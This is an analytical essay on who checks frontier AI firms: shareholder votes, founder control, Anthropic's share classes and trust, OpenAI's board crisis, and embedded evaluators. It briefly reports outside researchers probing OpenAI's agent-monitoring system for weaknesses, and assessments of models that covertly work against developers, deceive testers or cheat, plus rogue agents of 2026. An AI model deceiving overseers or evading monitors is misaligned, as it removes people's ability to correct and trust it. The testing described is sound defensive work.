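Shareholders of listed American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* presents a survey of those about AI by ISS, a firm that advises investors on voting. The subjects it lists include board oversight, child safety, training data, misinformation, weapons, jobs, and the energy and water that data centres use, but not loss of control over AI. Support for AI proposals fell over the period, as it did for environmental and social proposals generally. The fall was less steep for AI proposals, except those about the environment.

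Every proposal in the table failed. ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go “Beyond Platitudes”* gives some of the early results. For 2026, Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the company's official count, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) takes its totals from Alphabet's own filing.

| Company and date | Proposal | All votes in favour | Estimate without insiders' votes |
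|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | 21% | – |
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on the company's use of AI | 37.5% | – |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | About 17% | – |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on how AI affects climate targets | 18.4% | – |
| Meta, May 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
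| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 12.2% | 38% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta, May 2026 | One share, one vote | 26.5% | 85% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | One share, one vote | 31.1% | 96% |

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). But when shareholders voted on the same question two years in a row, support hardly changed. Excluding abstentions, support for a report on AI data use went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet. The latest fall in the average is therefore probably due more to new, unpopular proposals than to investors changing their minds. For example,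 a proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon won 0.001% support.

Of these proposals, the one on Alphabet's audit committee comes closest to addressing who controls AI. It would have made the committee formally responsible for AI risks to human rights. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* gives the full text. Supporters complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' duties in October 2025. The board replied that it already had the technical knowledge and had just created its risk and compliance committee. Glass Lewis thinks that some investors may also have worried about overloading the audit committee, and that investors rarely overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy.

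Companies can also keep proposals off the ballot. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, used to review most companies' requests to exclude proposals, but it stopped for the 2026 season. Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025, and four still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of them went to a vote.

### What founders' votes hide

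Some shares in Alphabet and Meta carry ten votes each, and insiders hold nearly all of them. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have about 53% at Alphabet. The official voting results therefore reveal little about what other shareholders think.

A simple formula gives an estimate of support among outside shareholders. If insiders hold a share c of the votes and all oppose a proposal that wins a share s overall, then every vote in favour came from outsiders, who hold 1 − c. Support among outsiders is therefore s/(1 − c). At Meta in 2026, 27% backed an annual vote on executive pay. With c = 0.61, outside support comes to 0.27/0.39, or about 69%.

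That calculation assumes that everyone votes, but many outside shareholders did not. Zuckerberg's 3.42bn votes were therefore a larger share of those cast, and c was about 0.69. This raises the estimate of outside support to 87%, the figure in *Meta AGM Results*. UAO Research (2026), a service for large investors, mistook the 27% for support for an AI proposal. Meta's filing shows that the most popular AI proposal won 10.2% of all votes cast, or about a third of outside votes.

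These estimates are maximums, and outside support was lower if some insiders did not vote or supported a proposal. Even so, founders' votes defeated the proposals for one share, one vote, which outsiders at both companies favoured overwhelmingly. The AI proposals would have failed without those votes, because most outsiders also opposed them.

Founder control can also keep proposals off later ballots. A company may exclude a proposal from later meetings if it got less than 5% at its first vote. Alphabet's ten-vote shares made up about 68% of the votes cast in 2026, so a proposal that insiders opposed needed roughly 15% of outside votes to reach 5% of the total. The audit committee proposal fell short, with an estimated 11.5% of outside votes. At Meta, shareholders proposed that the company publish separate results for each class of share. About 65% of outside votes were in favour, but Zuckerberg's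 votes defeated the proposal, so outside support still has to be estimated.

A vote against a director can at least embarrass a board. Norway's sovereign wealth fund opposed the re-election of John Elkann to Meta's board in 2026 and published its reasons. Elkann kept his seat with 82.7% of all votes, but only about 45% of the votes Zuckerberg did not control.

Large funds can also talk to companies in private. UAO Research argues that these talks may matter more than votes, and advises funds to save their campaigns for companies where a coalition of shareholders could win. But it also cites work by the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst on why index fund managers do too little to engage with companies. A manager who spends $1m on improving a company bears the full cost, but all shareholders benefit, including the clients of rival managers. A founder with a majority of the votes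 can also ignore what investors say in these talks.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic (2026) reports that its shares began trading on 19 November. The company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127bn shares to the public at $83 each, raising $93.5bn, and seven companies bought another $26bn of shares in a private sale. The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5tn, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

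Public investors got a claim on profits but almost no control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
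| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote decides most shareholder matters and elects the other three directors. The founders' single share carries more votes than all the Class A shares combined, so outside shareholders would lose even if they voted unanimously. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic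 stock, but this would not weaken their control.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to pursue Anthropic's public purpose rather than to enrich anyone. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that in 2023 the trust chose only one of the company's five directors, with the right to choose more later. Trustees cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They serve renewable one-year terms and appoint new trustees themselves.

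The trust's majority on the board is not secure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the trust's four directors has a special status: if the trust appoints that director, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and put the matter to a vote of employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. If employees sided with the committee against a new appointment, the trust might have only three directors, the same number as the founders elect. Under the charter in force before the flotation, the chief executive could break a tie. At the end of October one of the trust's board seats was empty, so its appointees were only half of the serving directors.

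Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The four trustees serving in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist who advises the government. They may be good judges of character and institutions, but they would need independent technical advice to challenge the company's account of a dangerous model.

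Class N shows that an investor can have leverage without votes. Amazon owns about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%. Neither can vote on general matters, but both supply the company with computing power. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for the equipment, and bought about $1bn of its shares in the private sale. Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, but cautions that this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

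### OpenAI's backers and the crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave its nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the commercial company. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest another $110bn in February 2026, which diluted those stakes. The foundation appoints the company's directors, so its control does not depend on being the largest shareholder. Under terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

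The crisis of 2023 is a reason to doubt that such rules are enough. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman because, it said, he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Legally, the board was about as well insulated from investors as a board can be. Microsoft had committed about $13bn to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Investors had also accepted documents warning them that the mission came before their profits.

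Microsoft's leverage did not depend on a board seat. It supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models, had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. That offer made the staff's threat to leave credible. Other investors pressed for Altman's return, and some explored whether they could sue. When he came back, most of the directors who had dismissed him agreed to leave. Microsoft then got a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

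The board never published evidence that Altman had endangered anyone, and it explained itself so poorly that even employees who cared about safety had little reason to support it. More of them might have supported a board that could point to a failed safety test, so the outcome was not simply a victory of profit over safety. Still, the episode shows that investors who cannot outvote a board may defeat it if they can offer its staff jobs and computing power elsewhere. Anthropic's trust would face the same difficulty if it tried to replace a popular chief executive.

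### Protection for caution, or the loss of a check

Anthropic gave its founders extra votes partly to insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. This could protect founders who act cautiously. If a delay cost the firm $10bn, shareholders in an ordinary company could vote to replace the directors, while at Anthropic they could only complain or sell. But the extra votes would also protect founders who took reckless risks from shareholders who wanted more caution.

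So far, outside shareholders have done little to check AI risk. Most of them voted against even a report on AI data use, and large investors in OpenAI used their leverage to restore its chief executive and remove limits on profit. Taking away shareholders' votes therefore seems to have done little harm to safety. This evidence is limited, because the recorded votes concern present-day harms and nobody has asked Alphabet's or Meta's shareholders about slowing the race to superintelligence. Universal owners, who would bear losses across the whole economy, might vote differently on that question.

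Insulation from shareholders does not make anyone careful, either. Zuckerberg is as well protected as Anthropic's founders, and no trust can replace most of Meta's board. Insulated founders also still have a financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's founders owned about 240m ordinary shares, worth about $20bn at the offer price. A founder who gave away four-fifths of them would still have about $4bn that depended on the share price.

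Anthropic's structure is therefore safer than Meta's only if the trust can act independently of the founders when they disagree. Outsiders cannot know whether it can until such a disagreement occurs. The trust could make its independence easier to judge by publishing its reasons when it appoints or removes a director, and by hiring its own technical advisers. According to KSL, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms after most of the founders have left. A hostile buyer would then need more than one election to take over the board, but ordinary shareholders would also have to wait longer to remove bad directors.

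### Hundreds of billions already promised

Spending commitments put pressure on an AI firm even if its shareholders have no votes. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900bn, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which about $70.7bn is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter as $16.8bn, or about $67bn a year. Without growth, a year's revenue would not quite cover those payments, let alone salaries.

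Anthropic expects to keep about $117bn from its flotation after fees, which would cover the first year's payments but only 13% of the total. It has to keep growing to pay for the rest of what it has ordered. On Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, Anthropic also says that its business will lose to rivals unless AI speeds up AI development, which is the process that Amodei wants the industry to slow.

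A firm with such commitments can still pause. While it delays its next model, it can keep selling its existing ones and use the computers to serve customers or run safety tests. In the worst case, where everything Anthropic pays for in those 12 months stood idle, a six-week pause would waste about $8bn and a year-long pause the full $70.7bn. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, so the commitments evidently leave room for a short delay. An extra year or two, which Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, would be much harder to afford if rivals carried on and took the customers whose payments were meant to cover the bills.

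Commitments can also be less binding than they sound. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's at about $1.4tn over eight years, but by February 2026 the company was telling investors to expect about $600bn of spending on computing by 2030. Some of the difference comes from the shorter period, but plans on this scale evidently change. A signed lease is harder to get out of than a plan, which matters when judging whether a firm could afford to stop.

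Financing terms can add to the pressure. AMD, a chip maker, had agreed to buy up to $5bn of Anthropic's shares as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached certain milestones. Under such an agreement, a firm receives money for installing chips on schedule, regardless of its safety test results. AMD paid $2.5bn of the $5bn at the flotation without waiting for the milestones, and Google immediately bought shares with $10bn of financing that had been conditional. Anthropic therefore has more cash that it can keep even if it slows down, but less financing to call on later.

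Suppliers that own shares in an AI firm could let it postpone deliveries without penalty when a model fails a safety test. They would lose some income for a few weeks or months. But Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $200bn at the offer price, so a disaster at Anthropic could cost Google far more than leaving some chips idle. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it might even gain customers from the delay.

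## What NGOs can do: evidence, scrutiny and pressure

An NGO cannot withhold chips or fine anyone, and it has few shares to vote, so it can change what an AI firm does only through other people, such as officials who adopt its draft law or engineers who fix a fault it has found. Its influence is hard to measure because these people usually have other reasons to act.

### Tests, laws and lawsuits

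Some NGOs test AI models and the systems meant to control them. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents. They found several new weaknesses, which gave OpenAI a chance to repair them before an agent or a hacker exploited them. METR also prototyped the idea behind AI firms' safety frameworks.

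NGOs also help to write laws. In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill, which means helping to draft it and find votes for it. An arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, co-sponsored an AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Encode, a youth-led campaign group, and two other NGOs sponsored SB 53, a narrower and less demanding bill that became law a year later.

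Lawsuits can work even without a verdict. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used an Illinois privacy law to sue Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet. Clearview settled in 2022 and agreed not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. The ACLU could get this settlement because Illinois lets people sue over the misuse of their faces, but no comparable law lets people sue over a risk of extinction.

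Public campaigns have also helped block laws. In 2025 a budget bill in Congress would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Child-safety groups, unions and AI safety groups campaigned against the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Many governors and attorneys general from both parties had also objected, so NGOs were only partly responsible for the result.

The clearest example of a campaign changing an AI firm's structure comes from OpenAI. In December 2024 the company announced a plan under which its nonprofit parent would have kept shares but lost control. More than 60 California charities, and a separate group of legal scholars and former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders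 and talking to the two attorneys general. The campaigners did not save the cap on investors' returns. They succeeded on control largely because the attorneys general already had legal power over charitable assets, so the campaigners had only to give them a reason to use it.

Criticising a rich company can be expensive. Later in 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. A large company can easily afford to answer such a demand, but a group with a handful of staff may have to stop its other work to do so.

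NGOs can also get rivals to agree in public. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Founders and scientists from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other competing firms signed it. They would probably have been less willing to sign if one of the firms had written it. The statement was not binding, but the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at it carefully, and five months later he hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

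### Grades and signatures

The Future of Life Institute rates AI firms in its AI Safety Index. The Winter 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The Institute's staff collected evidence from public documents and a survey of the firms. A panel of eight outside experts then graded each firm from A to F in each area. The survey, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published with the firms' answers, asked any firm that kept its whistleblowing policy private to explain why.

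Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall in that edition, and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai each got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. No firm scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is at least as capable as humans. The Institute published another edition in summer 2026.

The grades make it easy for journalists and recruits to compare firms. But a firm can raise its grade by disclosing more without becoming any safer, and a careful firm that ignores the survey may get a low grade. The overall grade is also an average, so good policies on current harms can offset the lack of a credible plan to control superintelligence. For readers worried mainly about extinction, the separate grade for existential safety is more useful.

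The Institute's statement on superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for something much more drastic: "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 800 well-known people signed at the start, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. By the end of the year, more than 100,000 people had signed.

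No country has adopted the prohibition, but Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently, and Hashim and colleagues describe growing calls in Congress for bans on recursive self-improvement. The statement may have helped by showing politicians that the idea appeals to both left and right, although the rogue agents of 2026 probably did more. Its brevity attracted signatures, but it left open who would judge whether scientists agreed and whether "public" means Americans or everyone the technology could kill.

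### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also be dangerous while only the firm's staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on the firm's own monitoring and procedures. An embedded evaluator works inside the firm, ideally with access like an employee's, and can watch a model during training and question the people who build it.

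Anthropic began giving a team from METR access to its internal AI tools in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company can't veto their reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

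The right to publish improves on earlier terms. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto can influence what an evaluator writes even if the firm never uses it.

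METR's most important finding so far came from a separate assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and began before the embedded arrangement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed researchers, but did not ask to use the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI.

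In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions were defensible, but the public one sounded more reassuring, and readers learned this only because an outsider had seen both. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's findings led many people to expect recursive self-improvement sooner.

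Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. METR was able to state its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. His argument has some force, because publishing methods for faster AI research could worsen the race METR warns about. Anthropic could still let a second evaluator or a government agency check METR's reading of the redacted evidence.

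METR has also disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After an earlier review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public report.

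### Four assessors at OpenAI

After Amodei promised employee-like access, Altman promised the same at OpenAI. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it is | What it will examine | Length or scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Safety lab that also offers a monitoring product | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months |
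| Goodfire | Company | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Nonprofit | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One run at first; a test of OpenAI's monitoring may follow |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |

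Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. OpenAI had to approve each member of the team, and it decides whether to grant any further access the team requests. It provides computing power and workspace but pays Transluce nothing. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may disclose whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it can study at least one of them. Transluce will give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes to that committee.

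The ban on discussing internal models leaves a large gap in oversight. If Transluce found that an internal model had deceived its testers, the board committee would know, but the public and the state's regulators might not.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats as essential the right to explain publicly how the terms limited its work. The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could decline to confirm the story. Apollo could then say only that a refusal had limited its conclusions.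 OpenAI can also ask all four assessors to delay publication, for example while it repairs a security flaw.

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, but points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the earlier, stronger pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the gap may shrink.

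### Who can end the access

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The same problem exists at OpenAI. Transluce's published terms explain how to escalate a dispute but not who may end the pilot, and no American law requires either firm to admit evaluators. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas an AI firm could let an agreement lapse just as a model became alarming.

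Ending an arrangement would at least attract attention, because an evaluator that lost its access could say so. This can deter a firm only if the public finds out. But in a pilot assessment of several firms in early 2026, METR offered a "silent exit option", which let a company withdraw without publicity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* admits that the need for good relations with companies influenced this choice and others. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between firms, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and is more open about its compromises than most auditors, but its account shows how an evaluator can soften its work without being told to.

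Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a firm's decisions. None of the arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI lets an evaluator stop a release, and for now evaluators depend on the goodwill of the firms they assess. A law could guarantee access and require a firm to answer serious findings before a release. Amodei's proposed legislation would make embedded evaluators compulsory at every frontier firm.

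### Money from AI fortunes

Evaluators also need money. METR relies on donations and has raised commitments of about $71m in six months. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI firms, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from those firms. Gyges raises a different objection, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI firms and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR could assign different people to the assessment, but there are few experts in evaluating frontier models, and many of them know each other.

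Money from AI can also reach NGOs indirectly. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranked Anthropic and OpenAI joint first. His ties to both Anthropic and the Institute are a reason for an outside panel to set the index's grades, as one does, but they are weak evidence of bias because the Institute campaigns for a ban on what Anthropic is trying to build.

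Epoch AI's *Funders* shows how much a research group can depend on one funder. In October 2026 Epoch, which tracks progress in AI, received $22.7m from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's grants to Epoch since March 2025 total at least $34.6m. Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made their fortune from Facebook and invested early in Anthropic. Epoch publishes every donation of $70,000 or more, so readers can at least take its funding into account.

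Future donations could be much larger. The shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away were worth roughly $112bn at the offer price. If 1% of that went to AI safety groups, it would be nearly 16 times what METR raised in those six months. Even a group that has never taken money from Anthropic's founders may hesitate to offend people who might later fund its whole field.

Some assessors are companies with their own commercial interests. The consultancy Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1bn over five years in building capacity for such work, and that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Accenture has far more people and money than METR, but a damning report could harm its own business, because it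 agreed in 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's models for clients. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire declined. This suggests some independence, but Mowshowitz adds that Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like a contractor's.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The argument over funding became public in November 2026, when critics signed the "MisAnthropic Statement". They accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories, whom Hashim and colleagues call strange bedfellows, include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the philosopher Émile P. Torres, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and an entrepreneur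 who uses the pseudonym "Beff Jezos" and wants AI to advance faster. They agree on very little else, so the statement shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread but not what the signatories would do about it.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and signed the statement, said that many AI safety groups had privately agreed with it but felt unable to sign "without risking relationships or future funding". He concluded that Anthropic had almost captured the groups that are supposed to hold it accountable.

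Nobody outside those conversations can check this claim, because Hendrycks did not name the groups or say how many there were. He has also advised xAI, an Anthropic competitor. Some groups may have cited fear of losing funding because it was easier than telling him they disagreed, and others may have disliked the statement's tone or its focus on one company. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, safety advocates were already clashing over strategy that month. Still, the incentive he describes exists, and a group afraid of losing funding would be unlikely to say so in public.

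METR's findings contradicted Anthropic on an important point that autumn, which is evidence against complete capture. But METR had already protected itself by refusing donations from AI firms' staff. An evaluator also has a legitimate reason not to sign such a statement, much as an auditor wouldn't join a campaign against a company while examining its accounts. The claim is more worrying when applied to research and campaign groups that have no confidential access to protect. If they stay silent to please future donors, the public loses the critics who were free to speak.

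Amodei generally replies to such criticism that a careful firm near the front makes the whole industry safer. According to a *New York Times* account quoted by Hashim and colleagues, when some employees asked whether Anthropic should stop training better models even if its rivals did not, he rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists. Within two weeks Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run, though there is no evidence that the activists caused the delay.

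### Whom NGOs answer to

An American nonprofit answers to its board, the tax authorities, a state attorney general and its donors, who can stop giving. Most AI safety groups have no members who can vote out their leaders, and the 100,000 people who signed the statement on superintelligence had no say in how the Future of Life Institute would use their names. NGOs therefore have a weak claim to speak for the public, even when the public agrees with them. Their evidence can still be good, because the accuracy of a test doesn't depend on whether the tester was elected.

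NGOs can also make harmful mistakes. Wrongly clearing a model could encourage a reckless release, and a false alarm could delay a useful medicine. Evaluators that hold firms' secrets are also targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using a common standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator did so, outsiders could compare how much freedom each one had.

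The people who evaluate and criticise AI firms come mostly from the countries that already dominate AI. According to Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's staff work across the United States and Europe. All four of OpenAI's assessors began in California or London, and their first projects concern alignment and monitoring. These subjects are urgent, but a nurse in Lagos might also want to know whether a model gives dangerous advice in Yoruba, and a worker who labels training images in Nairobi might ask who checks how an AI firm's contractors treat him.

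The Global Index on Responsible AI, produced by a research centre in South Africa, relies on researchers from every region working in their own languages. Adams and colleagues found that in the Global South, binding rules covered 22% of the policy areas where a framework was in force, compared with 58% in the Global North. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation, blames funders such as himself for some of this weakness. He says they have preferred to pay for AI literacy campaigns and conferences, which are easy to measure and offend nobody, and have been slower to fund groups that challenge governments and companies.

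Dhar wants the countries most exposed to AI to help negotiate global rules, rather than being consulted after others have designed them. The index depends on grants from the Canadian and British governments, so even research led from the South may need Northern money. A donor could fund a group in Nairobi for several years without choosing what it studies, but the group would still need a developer's permission to test a model before release.

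## Where the actors' interests conflict and where they agree

Actors can conflict over goals, over who gains, or over whether they trust each other, and each kind of conflict needs a different remedy. For example, a developer that refuses to let a group in Nairobi test its model may not care how the model treats people there. It may care, but want someone else to pay for the testing. Or it may be willing to pay, but fear that the testers will leak its secrets.

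The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over goals. The Pentagon wanted to use AI for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to support fully autonomous weapons. Knowing more about each other would not have settled the dispute, so either someone with authority had to decide or the two had to part. Conflicts over who gains are easier to settle by bargaining. For example, two firms may both want safety tests for large models but disagree about how large a model must be to require testing, because the threshold determines which firms pay for tests.

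A lack of trust can divide actors even when they want the same thing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if all his rivals joined. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

### A model of the race

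Bostrom and colleagues warn that developers in a race may cut safety research, refuse delays and reject methods of control that make an AI system slower or more expensive to run. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already turned this worry into a simple mathematical model:

1. Several teams, n in number, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
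2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions cost a team some of its chance of winning.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity. When it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

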